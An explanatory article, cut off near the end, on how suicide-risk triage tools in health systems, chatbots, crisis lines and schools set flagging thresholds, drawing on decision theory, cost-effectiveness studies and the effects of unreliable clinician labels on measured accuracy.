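# Setting thresholds for AI suicide-risk triage when errors are unequal and labels are unreliable

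## What suicide-risk triage systems do and how their errors are counted

Suicide-risk triage sorts people by their apparent risk of suicide or self-harm to decide who gets which response and how soon. Clinicians and crisis counsellors have long done this by interview and judgment, and software now does part of the sorting in hospitals, on crisis lines, in schools and inside general-purpose chatbots. These systems share much the same design. A model turns information about a person, such as a medical history, a few text messages or a web search, into a score, and an action follows when the score reaches a set threshold. The action can range from showing a banner with a helpline number to calling the police.

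### Four kinds of system

Health-record models score patients who already have records with a health service. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* (Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a prominent early example built on the records of seven US health systems. Its 313 input variables covered up to five years before a visit: age, sex, neighbourhood income, diagnoses, past attempts, emergency care, psychiatric medication and, for the minority of patients who had filled one in, a depression questionnaire. The model estimated each patient's risk of attempting or dying by suicide in the 90 days after the visit.

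The US Veterans Health Administration runs a model of this type, REACH VET, across the whole country. As *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* sets out, the model runs once a month, predicts each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days, and flags the top 0.1% for outreach and extra care. In 2021 that came to about 6,800 patients a month. (*Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* gives the prediction window as twelve months. The difference is not trivial, since a longer window contains more deaths.)

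Chatbot classifiers are models, separate from the chatbot itself, that scan conversations as they happen. Anthropic uses one on Claude.ai to detect possible suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide or plans for it, and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. If it flags a conversation, a banner with helplines appears, and any further step is up to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system in which adult users can nominate a friend or relative to be alerted. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send a short notice, which includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete that review in under an hour.

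Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account, again with human review of every flagged chat. It also said that Meta was building a way to reach the emergency services for users of any age. Google had no parent alert for Gemini in early November 2026, but *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that Google appeared to be working on one.

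Everyone in a crisis line's queue has already asked for help, so the software only has to decide the order in which they are answered. When Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers counselling by text message, began in 2013, counsellors read the whole queue and picked the most urgent person by instinct. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* describes how the charity replaced this method with an algorithm that ranks waiting texters by predicted severity. Counsellors still answer every conversation. A ranking error makes someone wait longer, which may be serious for a person in immediate danger.

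School monitoring software screens pupils who have not asked for help. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools*, these tools generally monitor school-issued devices and school-owned accounts. The software scans searches, emails and documents, and sends school staff an alert with the pupil's name and the flagged text. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), the most comprehensive survey of these companies, identified 14 of them through procurement records and coded their websites. Ten reported using AI to flag content, and only six had human reviewers. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, in and out of school. Two had staff who handled crises themselves and could contact law enforcement at their own discretion.

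### What a system is asked to detect

"At risk" can mean several different things, and a system's apparent performance depends heavily on which of them its builders chose.

Death by suicide is the outcome people most want to prevent and the one recorded most reliably. For the veterans' model, *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* identified deaths from cause-of-death data. But suicide deaths are very rare. In the seven-system data that Boudreaux and colleagues discuss, nearly three million patients made about 20 million visits, and 1,240 suicide deaths and 24,133 attempts occurred within 90 days of those visits. A model that predicts attempts therefore has about nineteen times as many cases to learn from and to find.

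Attempts are harder to record than deaths. The veterans study identified them from diagnosis codes and staff reports of suicidal behaviour and overdose, so it missed any attempt that nobody reported. National figures suggest that the omission could be large. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.2 million attempts and more than 48,000 deaths in the United States in 2024, or about 45 attempts per death. The veterans study's ratio is lower, as one would expect if many attempts never reach a medical record, although the populations differ and the ratios are not strictly comparable.

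Software that has only text to analyze usually tries to detect suicidal ideation. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) defines ideation to include passive thoughts, such as wishing not to exist, as well as active thoughts and explicit plans. It distinguishes ideation from non-suicidal self-injury, which is deliberate self-harm without intention to die. Its scheme allows one label per message, so a message that contains both is labeled as only one of them.

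*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a range from self-injury without suicidal intent through passive and active ideation to planning, preparation and attempt, with people moving in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. Someone has to decide where to divide that range before a classifier's outputs can be counted as right or wrong. Cases near the dividing line are likely to be harder to classify. When language models sorted transcripts of Arabic helpline calls into two risk categories in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), lower-severity ideation was harder to distinguish than high-risk ideation.

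The last possible target is a clinician's or counsellor's judgment that a person is at high risk. Crisis Text Line's model uses this target. The organisation's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains that engineers trained an early version on the first few messages from texters whom counsellors later rated as high-risk in a survey after the conversation. Such a model predicts the counsellor's opinion at the end of the conversation. This may be the right target for ordering a queue, but nobody in this arrangement learns what happened to the texter afterwards.

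The choice of target also determines which flags count as mistakes. Suppose a system flags a man who has thought about suicide every day for a month but makes no attempt. The flag is correct if the target is ideation and a false alarm if the target is an attempt within 30 days, although few clinicians would regret receiving it.

### The person's risk and the chatbot's reply

Much public testing of chatbots measures whether the chatbot answers a distressed user well, which is different from whether a system detects that the user is at risk. A chatbot may give a kind, sensible reply with a helpline number to everyone who sounds sad, without distinguishing people in danger from people having a bad week. A classifier may also correctly alert a human reviewer while the chatbot's own reply is poor.

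VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health, rates chatbot replies. One language model plays a user in distress, and another judges the chatbot's side of the conversation on five dimensions. The first is called "Detects Potential Risk", but Belli and colleagues warn against using it alone as a measure of detection accuracy. The test also does not cover anything outside the text of the reply, including pop-ups and hand-overs to human staff, where most of the triage described above takes place. Anthropic's late-2025 account of its safeguards gives detailed scores for how often Claude models reply appropriately, but no figure for how many at-risk users the banner classifier catches or misses.

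Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues use two separate steps. A model first assigns each user message to a crisis category, and a later step grades the chatbot's reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The second step depends on the first because the grader uses criteria written for the assigned category. If the first step labels a suicidal message as anxiety, the second step grades the reply as a response to anxiety.

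### Counting the errors

To define the standard measures, suppose that 100 of 100,000 people will attempt suicide in the period considered. That share, 0.1%, is the prevalence. A tool flags 80 of those 100 people and 4,995 of the other 99,900.

| | Will attempt | Will not attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 4,995 (false alarms) | 5,075 |
| Not flagged | 20 (misses) | 94,905 (true negatives) | 94,925 |
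| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the tool flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged, here 94,905 out of 99,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are at risk, here 80 out of 5,075, or 1.6%. A counsellor who met everyone on the list would see about 62 people who were not going to attempt suicide for each one who was, and would not see 20 others who were going to attempt it, because the tool had not flagged them.

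The tool still has some use, because the people on its list are about sixteen times as likely to attempt suicide as the group as a whole. A low PPV is also not unique to software. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted in Saltz and Leibowicz).

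Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The tool scores 95.0%, but a tool that never flagged anybody would score 99.9% and miss all 100 people. Boudreaux and colleagues therefore recommend measures that account for how rare cases are.

PPV depends on the group as well as on the tool:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

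When prevalence is very low, false positives far outnumber true positives. In 2021 the annual suicide rate was about 150 per 100,000 among veterans in contact with the health service's justice programmes, about 40 among its other patients, and 18 among US adults who were not veterans. If the invented tool were used to predict suicide within the year, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be 2.3% in the first group, 0.6% in the second and 0.3% in the third. PPV depends this heavily on the population, so a school can learn almost nothing from a PPV that a vendor quotes from a psychiatric clinic.

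In this example, PPV would improve more from higher specificity than from higher sensitivity. If the tool caught all 100 people at risk and kept its 95% specificity, PPV would rise only from 1.6% to 2.0%. If it kept its 80% sensitivity and reached 99% specificity, false alarms would fall to 999 and PPV would rise to 7.4%. Raising the threshold of a given model increases specificity, but the model would also miss some of the 80 at-risk people it now flags.

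A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 2% of people scored at 2% have the outcome. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV do not measure this. Multiplying every score in the example by ten, and the threshold to match, would leave all four cells of the table unchanged, and so all three measures, but a clinician who read "16%" beside a name would be badly misled. A rule such as "act when the risk exceeds 2%" also depends on calibration, because it works as intended only if a score of 2% corresponds to a real risk of about 2%. A programme that flags by rank, as REACH VET does with its top 0.1%, can tolerate poor calibration because it needs only the order of the scores. It also flags the same share of patients in good months and bad, which keeps its workload steady.

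Readers also need to check the unit behind any published figure, because 80 per cent of visits is not the same as 80 per cent of people or conversations. The seven-system study scored visits, and its patients averaged nearly seven visits each, so one person could be counted many times. Chatbot companies may count conversations, and school vendors may count alerts.

### Unequal errors and an unreliable answer key

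The table counts a miss and a false alarm equally, though they are not equally bad. A miss can end in death, while a false alarm may do very little harm. In Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024), a school counsellor recalls a phone call about a young pupil whose search about dying turned out to be simple curiosity, and she still values the software. But false alarms can be more harmful than this. Saltz and Leibowicz point to people with a high-risk label who are no longer in acute distress and may come to harm within the psychiatric system, and to many others who hide suicidal thoughts for fear of involuntary hospitalisation. False alarms can also cause misses through alert fatigue. Boudreaux and colleagues note that an alert built on long-standing history tends to persist after treatment has worked. A clinician who has learned to ignore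 that alert may also ignore it when the patient is in danger.

Any threshold implies how many errors of one kind are acceptable to avoid one of the other, even if nobody has calculated the number. Meta is unusually open about which error it prefers. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, it alerts the parent and accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary. It does not say how many unnecessary alerts it would accept for each necessary one. Decision theory has a formula that converts such a ratio into a threshold.

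The other difficulty is that filling in the table's columns requires knowing who was at risk. This is nearly always known when the outcome is death, but labels for ideation or high risk are human judgments, and raters disagree. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gathered some 239,000 user messages from 12 public mental-health datasets, found that only 0.5% had labels and that these were often wrong, and discarded them. Four experts then labelled 206 of the messages and reached only moderate agreement (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.55, where 1 is perfect). When the system is right and the label is wrong, the result is still counted as the system's error. Wrong labels distort the table more when few people are at risk. If raters in the invented example correctly marked all 100 people at risk but wrongly marked just one in a thousand of the rest, they would add about 100 people to the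 "at risk" column, and half of its entries would be wrong.

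## Where the threshold should lie in decision theory

Suppose that a person's probability of being at risk is p. Flagging this person does some good if they are at risk and some harm if they are not. Call the net benefit of flagging a true case B and the cost of a false alarm C. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, so the rule is to flag when

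p > C ÷ (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, whatever units the two are in. If B is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 in 100. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) brought this reasoning into medicine for doctors who have to choose whether to treat, test or wait before they are sure of a diagnosis.

### What B measures

B is the difference that flagging makes to a person at risk. It is easy to overstate because the follow-up action usually averts only a small part of the harm of a death or an attempt. Suppose that an attempt is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and that the action prevents one attempt in ten. Flagging a true case then averts, on average, 100 times the harm of a false alarm. The action also burdens the person at risk as much as a false alarm would, so B is 99 and the threshold is 1%. Setting B to 1,000 would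 lower the threshold to about 0.1% and flag many people for whom the action does more harm than good.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same result by a shorter route for treatments that aim to prevent an event. The threshold is the harm of the treatment, as a fraction of the harm of the event, divided by the share of events that the treatment prevents. Here that is 0.001 ÷ 0.1, or 1%. This formula assumes that the treatment prevents the same share of events at every level of risk. An action that works half as well needs a threshold twice as high. If the action prevents nothing, B is −1, and no threshold justifies flagging anyone, even people who are certain to attempt suicide.

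That last case is a real possibility. *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* compared patients leaving a psychiatric ward that offered a brief prevention programme with similar patients leaving other wards, and found no observable difference in attempts or suicides. The comparison was not randomised, and other brief programmes have done better. Still, a team cannot set a value for B until it can estimate what share of attempts its follow-up prevents.

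### What a false alarm costs

C depends on what the system does after it flags someone. A user can dismiss an unnecessary helpline banner in a second, but the most drastic responses include involuntary psychiatric holds and police "wellness" checks. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* names both as possible harms and warns that the harm may differ between groups of patients.

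Staff time is the easiest cost to count. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, assume that every flagged patient needs a 15-minute appointment costing $76. In the invented example of 100,000 people, the 4,995 false alarms would take about 1,250 hours and cost about $380,000. Those hours would be unavailable for other patients, some of whom are at risk themselves.

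Treatment also burdens the person who receives it. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* (Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues, 2022) deducts 0.05 for this burden on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The figure comes from a study of how the public rates the effects of antipsychotic treatment. Over a year, the deduction equals losing about 18 days of healthy life.

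Other harms have no such figures. An alert to a parent or school takes away some of the pupil's privacy, whether or not the alert was right. False alarms may also discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people already hide such thoughts for fear of hospitalisation, and each unwanted police visit may persuade the person, and anyone who hears about it, to say less next time. Neither of the two economic models includes this effect. Ross and colleagues also left out stigma, because they had no data on it from primary care. C is therefore probably higher than the published figures suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

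### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold formula concerns one person. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the same reasoning into a score for a whole model, one that needs only the data on which researchers test the model. Flagging a group of people is worth B for each true positive and costs C for each false alarm. Dividing the total by B expresses it in units of true cases, and C ÷ B is the same as t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the threshold. So

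net benefit = true positives − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)

Published figures usually divide this by the number of people. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that analysts calculate it over a range of thresholds and compare the model with two default policies, intervening on everyone and intervening on no one. A decision curve is the resulting graph. The invented tool, which flags 80 of the 100 people who will attempt suicide and 4,995 who will not, gives these results:

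| Threshold | False alarms equal in weight to one true case | Net benefit of the tool | Flagging everyone | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 29.5 | −909 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | −21.9 | −1,939 | 0 |

At a 1% threshold, the 4,995 false alarms weigh as much as 50.5 true cases (4,995 ÷ 99), and using the tool is better than flagging nobody by the equivalent of 29.5 true cases. At 2%, the false alarms weigh as much as 101.9 true cases, and the service would do better to switch the tool off or shorten its list. The same people are flagged in both rows, which differ only in the weight of a false alarm, about twice as high at 2%.

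If follow-up prevents one attempt in ten, following up the 80 true cases prevents eight attempts. The burden of following up all 5,075 flagged people is as bad as about five attempts. A net benefit of 29.5 is therefore worth about three prevented attempts, not 29.5.

The tool breaks even at a threshold of 1.6%, which is also its PPV. In general, a list of flagged people is better than no list whenever its PPV is above the threshold. But PPV is an average, and the threshold applies to each person's own risk. A list with a PPV of 1.6% may include thousands of people whose risk is 0.3%, and at a 1% threshold the service should take them off the list.

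### Flagging everyone, or nobody

In the example, flagging everyone is better than using the tool only if the threshold is below 0.021%, which is the risk among the people the tool leaves unflagged. Some people favor flagging everyone because a missed case can end in death. If the action prevents one attempt in ten, that policy is justified only if an attempt is at least about 47,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is defensible when the action is showing a helpline banner, but hard to defend when it is a police visit.

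The argument still fails if a death is treated as infinitely bad. If even one false alarm in a million leads someone to hide their suicidal thoughts and die, then false alarms are infinitely bad too, and the formula gives no answer.

Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, also want services to treat everyone alike, but because they think sorting patients does not work. They cite Alex Pokorny's 1983 study, in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They propose aiming for an adequate standard of care for every patient. If care benefits people whether or not they would have attempted suicide, C is zero or less, and the formula also implies giving it to everyone. That does not help a service decide who should see a specialist therapist when there are too few therapists for everyone.

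The opposite argument is that a low PPV makes a tool useless. In *Prediction models for suicide attempts and deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) found that most of the models they reviewed had a PPV of 1% or less for suicide deaths, and concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use. Low PPVs have also changed policy. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025), guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide.

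Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that nobody can judge a PPV without knowing what action follows. Fazel helped to develop two of the tools in question, but the arithmetic supports their argument. Pokorny's predictions were right only 3.7% of the time, but that is nearly four times a 1% threshold.

The critics have a much stronger case about coercion. If an unnecessary involuntary admission is a tenth as bad as an attempt, and admission prevents half of attempts, the threshold is 20%. At 95% specificity, the models that Ross and colleagues reviewed had PPVs of 2% to 6% for attempts, far below that threshold. The same score may therefore justify a phone call but not an involuntary admission.

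### How accurate a model has to be

Ross and colleagues asked how accurate a model would have to be before US primary care should pay to act on it. They simulated a population in which about 175 people per 100,000 attempt suicide each year and 15 die by suicide. Every patient the model flagged was evaluated and then offered either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or about 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Nearly all patients accepted the calls, and 90% accepted the therapy. They assumed that whichever intervention a patient received, its effect would last 12 months, and they counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), that is, per extra year in full health.

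| | Phone follow-up | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts prevented among those treated | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per patient treated | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity (95% confidence interval) | 17% (7–37%) | 36% (23–60%) |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

The hypothetical tool's PPV of 1.6% for attempts would be high enough for the phone calls but slightly too low for therapy.

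CBT prevents more attempts than the calls but needs a higher PPV because it costs more. Once the evaluation and patients who decline are accounted for, CBT costs about six times as much per flagged patient and prevents nearly three times as many attempts, so its threshold is a little more than twice as high. Solving the formula for the value of preventing an attempt gives roughly $130,000 with either threshold. Medical care for a non-fatal attempt accounts for only about $11,000 of that. Most of the rest reflects the one in eleven simulated attempts that are fatal.

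Halving or doubling the population's risk hardly changed the required PPVs, but they doubled, to 1.6% and 3.4%, when each intervention prevented half as many attempts. At a stricter limit of $50,000 per QALY, a model would need 57% sensitivity to justify even the phone calls.

At 95% specificity, three published models had sensitivities between 26% and 48%, so all three met the standard for phone follow-up. A threshold near 1% is also normal in preventive medicine. Ross and colleagues point out that US guidelines already recommend anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat whose yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

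The main weakness is that most of the trials behind the effectiveness figures enrolled people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. When the study came out, there was no evidence on outpatients who were flagged by a model and had not asked for help, so Ross and colleagues called large-scale use premature. If the phone calls worked only a quarter as well in these outpatients, the required PPV would rise to about 3%.

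OxMIS estimates the 12-month suicide risk of people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorder. Botchway and colleagues' study of the tool used a 1% cut-off, assumed that extra treatment prevents one suicide in ten, and reported savings of up to £599 per patient. Two other assumptions account for essentially all of these savings. The first is that clinicians would give extra treatment, at £1,615 per person treated, to half of their patients without the tool but only a quarter with it, which saves an average of about £400 per patient. The second is that scoring the tool costs £57, while the assessment it replaces costs £253.

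The reported health gain, about 0.01 QALY per patient, also comes mostly from treating fewer people. The model covers only one year and assumes each suicide happens halfway through it, so a death counts as a loss of less than 0.4 QALY, however many decades the person might have lived. With those inputs, the extra treatment does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above roughly 80%, and treating nobody would look better than using either the tool or the clinicians' judgment. The study is therefore poor evidence for any threshold, including 1%.

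More recent studies report net benefit directly. *Evaluating the clinical utility of an easily applicable prediction model* (2024) followed 4,050 adults in Lausanne, of whom 48 reported an attempt during follow-up. One model used only age, sex, past attempts and any history of mental disorder. At seven thresholds from 0.5% to 2%, it had the highest net benefit in 97.4% of 700 repeated tests. This is encouraging for such a simple model, but each test included only ten people who had attempted suicide, all from the same sample as the training data, and any advantage, however small, counted as a win.

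Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, studied people in New South Wales with a history of treatment for opioid dependence. In an average month, about 46 of 28,000 had a recorded episode of self-harm or died by suicide. With a threshold of 0.15%, their model flagged about 5,167 people and found 69% of the cases. Only about 450 of those flags were new each month, so follow-up might be more manageable than if all of them were new.

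A threshold of 0.15% implies that finding one true case is worth about 666 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable for a brief check by staff who already see the patient. The decision curve cannot identify the best threshold, although Jones and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. Net benefit generally falls as the threshold rises, so choosing the highest point on the curve would favour whoever minds false alarms least. The threshold has to come from B and C before anyone draws the curve.

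### Calibrated scores and limited staff

The formula works only with calibrated scores. If a model overstates risk tenfold, a service that sets its threshold at 1% will really be acting at 0.1%, with a cost ratio that nobody chose. This can happen through ordinary technical decisions. Jones and colleagues trained their model on every self-harm event but only a sample of the other records, so events made up 2% of the training data and 0.16% of the population in a typical month. Without an adjustment, which the study describes, the raw scores would have been more than ten times too high. Scores from a chatbot classifier need the same scrutiny, since a "confidence" of 0.9 is not a 90% chance of anything until someone has checked it against outcomes or labels. (The labels may themselves be wrong, a problem for the next section.)

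Moving a model to a new population can also spoil its calibration. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* (2026) tested a British model that predicts metabolic illness on Dutch psychiatric patients. The model was better than the default policies only at thresholds of 25% or more, but after recalibration on Dutch data it was better from 17% upwards. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, found that over 90% of models had no validation on outside data. However, it identified five that performed well on such data, and it rejects blanket criticism of the field.

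A service with a fixed number of staff can avoid part of the problem by flagging people by rank, as REACH VET does. If its counsellors can see 500 people a month, it flags the 500 with the highest scores, and the 500th person's score is the cut-off. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes a similar approach in US health systems, whose leaders compare cut-offs at, for example, the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of scores, and weigh accuracy against capacity and the effectiveness of the intervention.

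Ranking patients by risk does not show how many of them to include, and the average risk of those included can mislead. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) reports results for a model that scores veterans leaving psychiatric wards. Of the 10% with the highest scores, 1.4% died by suicide within 180 days. The figure for the top 20% was 0.8%, which means that only about 0.2% of the people ranked between the top 10% and the top 20% died by suicide. A service with a threshold of 0.5% should therefore stop well short of 20%, even though the average for that group is above the threshold and even if it has the staff to continue.

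If instead the last person the staff have time to see has a risk far above C ÷ (B + C), the service is turning away people it could help, which is a reason to hire more staff.

### Who may set the ratio

B and C depend on what the action does and on how much someone minds each kind of harm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio subjective and expects it to vary between clinicians and between patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's view in the formula, so a patient who minds the harms of treatment five times as much as the standard calculation assumes has a threshold five times as high, such as 5% instead of 1%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also let clinicians influence the threshold and suggest, for instance, a higher one for admission when the patient has good support at home. In the health systems described above, the leaders choose the threshold. Ross and colleagues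 base their thresholds on what a payer would spend, using the US health economics convention of $150,000 per QALY.

Patients have a strong claim to set the threshold, since both errors happen to them. But a system usually has to act before anyone can ask what they want, and no patient can speak for the others who will wait longer while staff deal with a false alarm. Health-system leaders can see the whole budget, but the police won't be sent to their homes. Companies have an incentive to set a low threshold, because a publicised death after a missed warning can lead to lawsuits, while an unnecessary alert to a parent mostly harms the family. Human reviewers are expensive, however, which favours a high threshold, and neither incentive has much to do with the user's interests.

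It seems reasonable to let institutions decide how much staff time to spend, and to let the person concerned decide about intrusions such as calls to relatives wherever possible. For example, OpenAI's trusted-contact feature lets adults choose, before a crisis, who may hear from the company. Schools that monitor pupils' accounts generally have no such instructions from the pupils. They could at least publish how many false alarms they will accept for each true case, so that pupils and parents can object.

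## What unreliable labels do to measured error rates

When a triage tool is judged against clinicians' labels, errors in those labels can make a good tool look useless or a poor one look excellent. These errors distort some measures far more than others.

### A good tool and a fallible clinician

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 1,000 (1%) are at risk. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 900 of them and 4,950 of the others, so its PPV is 15.4%. To test the tool, a researcher asks a clinician to label all 100,000 people. The clinician recognises 80% of the people at risk and correctly clears 97% of the rest. The tool's errors are independent of the clinician's, so the tool is no more likely to miss an at-risk person whom the clinician also missed, and no more likely to flag a person not at risk whom the clinician also flagged.

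The clinician labels 3,770 people as at risk: 800 who are and 2,970 who are not. The tool flags 90% of the 800 and 5% of the 2,970, or about 868 people. The researcher sees only the labels, and so gets this table:

| | Labelled at risk | Labelled not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 868 | 4,982 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 2,902 | 91,248 | 94,150 |
| Total | 3,770 | 96,230 | 100,000 |

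Measured specificity is 94.8%, close to the true value. Measured sensitivity is 23% (868 of 3,770), but true sensitivity is 90%. Of the 2,902 apparent misses, only 80 are real. The other 2,822 are people whom the clinician wrongly labelled positive and the tool correctly did not flag.

This happens because only one person in 100 is at risk. Wrongly labelling 3% of the other 99 produces nearly four times as many false "at risk" labels as correct ones. But if the clinician never wrongly labelled anyone as at risk, measured sensitivity would be 90% however many real cases the clinician missed. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a reference test finds only half of all cases but never gives a false positive, and still measures another test's sensitivity correctly.

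The measured PPV, 14.8%, is close to the true 15.4%, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The clinician fails to recognise 180 of the 900 true cases on the tool's list and wrongly endorses about 148 of its false alarms. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives the point at which the errors cancel exactly. It comes when the true PPV equals

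(1 − label specificity) ÷ (2 − label sensitivity − label specificity)

which is 13% for this clinician. If the true PPV is higher than that, the measured one is too low, and if it is lower, the measured one is too high. The tool in the earlier sections had a PPV of 1.6%. Against labels of this quality it would appear to have 4.2%, and a service with a 2% threshold would keep a tool that it ought to switch off.

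The same tool and the same clinician give very different results in different populations:

| Prevalence | Share of "at risk" labels that are right | Measured sensitivity (true: 90%) | True PPV | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 7% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 21% | 23% | 15.4% | 14.8% |
| 10% | 75% | 69% | 67% | 54% |
| 30% | 92% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

As Foody points out, a tool's measured sensitivity is independent of prevalence only when the reference labels are perfect, though textbooks treat it as a fixed property of the tool. With imperfect labels, the same tool may have a measured sensitivity of 83% in a psychiatric clinic and 23% in a general population.

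### Errors that the tool and the clinician share

The tool and the clinician are unlikely to make independent errors when they read the same text. Both may mistake a dark joke for a suicide plan or miss a person who hides every sign of risk. A model trained on clinicians' labels may also reproduce their mistakes.

Foody simulated both situations with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, a classifier that was right 80% of the time and a reference that was right 90% of the time. With independent errors, the classifier's measured sensitivity was 50%. When the classifier also made all of the reference's mistakes, its measured sensitivity was 94%, and its measured PPV was 65% when the true value was 31%. In a further simulation, a classifier that was no better than chance had a respectable score because the reference shared its errors.

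In the example of 100,000 people, shared errors inflate measured PPV at a much lower overlap than they inflate measured sensitivity. If errors are independent, the tool flags 5% of the people whom the clinician wrongly labels. Measured PPV exceeds the true value once the tool flags just over 6% of them, but measured sensitivity does so only above 90%. If the tool flags half of them, measured PPV is 38%, which is too high, and measured sensitivity is 58%, which is still too low. If the errors overlapped completely, measured PPV would be 64% and measured sensitivity 100%.

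The effect of unreliable labels is better documented in dentistry than in psychiatry, because dentists can check an X-ray reading against a three-dimensional scan or the tissue itself. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image the AI analyzed. One commercial family of products had 92.3% sensitivity when compared with human readings of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in a different study that used separate scans, read by dentists who did not know the X-ray results. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference may not explain the whole gap. But if a lesion does not show on an X-ray, both the software and a dentist reading that X-ray will miss it, so comparing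 their readings cannot reveal the error.

Alkhattab and Bokhary separate this problem from incorporation bias, which arises when the tool's result helps to determine the label, for instance because the clinician saw the flag before deciding. Hiding the flag from the clinician prevents incorporation bias, but not errors that come from a source the tool and the reference share. Avoiding those errors requires a reference that uses information the tool did not have, such as an interview with the person or what happened later, although hospital and death records have errors of their own. They also stress that comparing the tool with a reference that shares its source cannot reveal even the direction of the error, because the comparison does not show how the tool behaves on cases that the human reader missed.

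Shared errors can also hide unfairness. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that a model may look accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces clinicians' past bias. For example, if clinicians have tended to overlook suicidal thoughts in older men, a model that also overlooks them will score well, because detecting a case the clinicians missed would count as a false alarm.

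### Percent agreement and kappa

Measuring a clinician's sensitivity directly would require knowing who is truly at risk, so researchers usually measure how much clinicians agree. Percent agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. Suppose two clinicians as accurate as the one above judged the same 100,000 people, again with independent errors. They would both label the same 729 people as at risk and both clear the same 93,189, so they would agree on 94% of cases.

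Most of this agreement would occur by chance. Each clinician labels 3.77% of people as at risk, and two raters who handed out that many labels at random would agree on 92.7% of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.939 − 0.927) ÷ (1 − 0.927), or 0.16.

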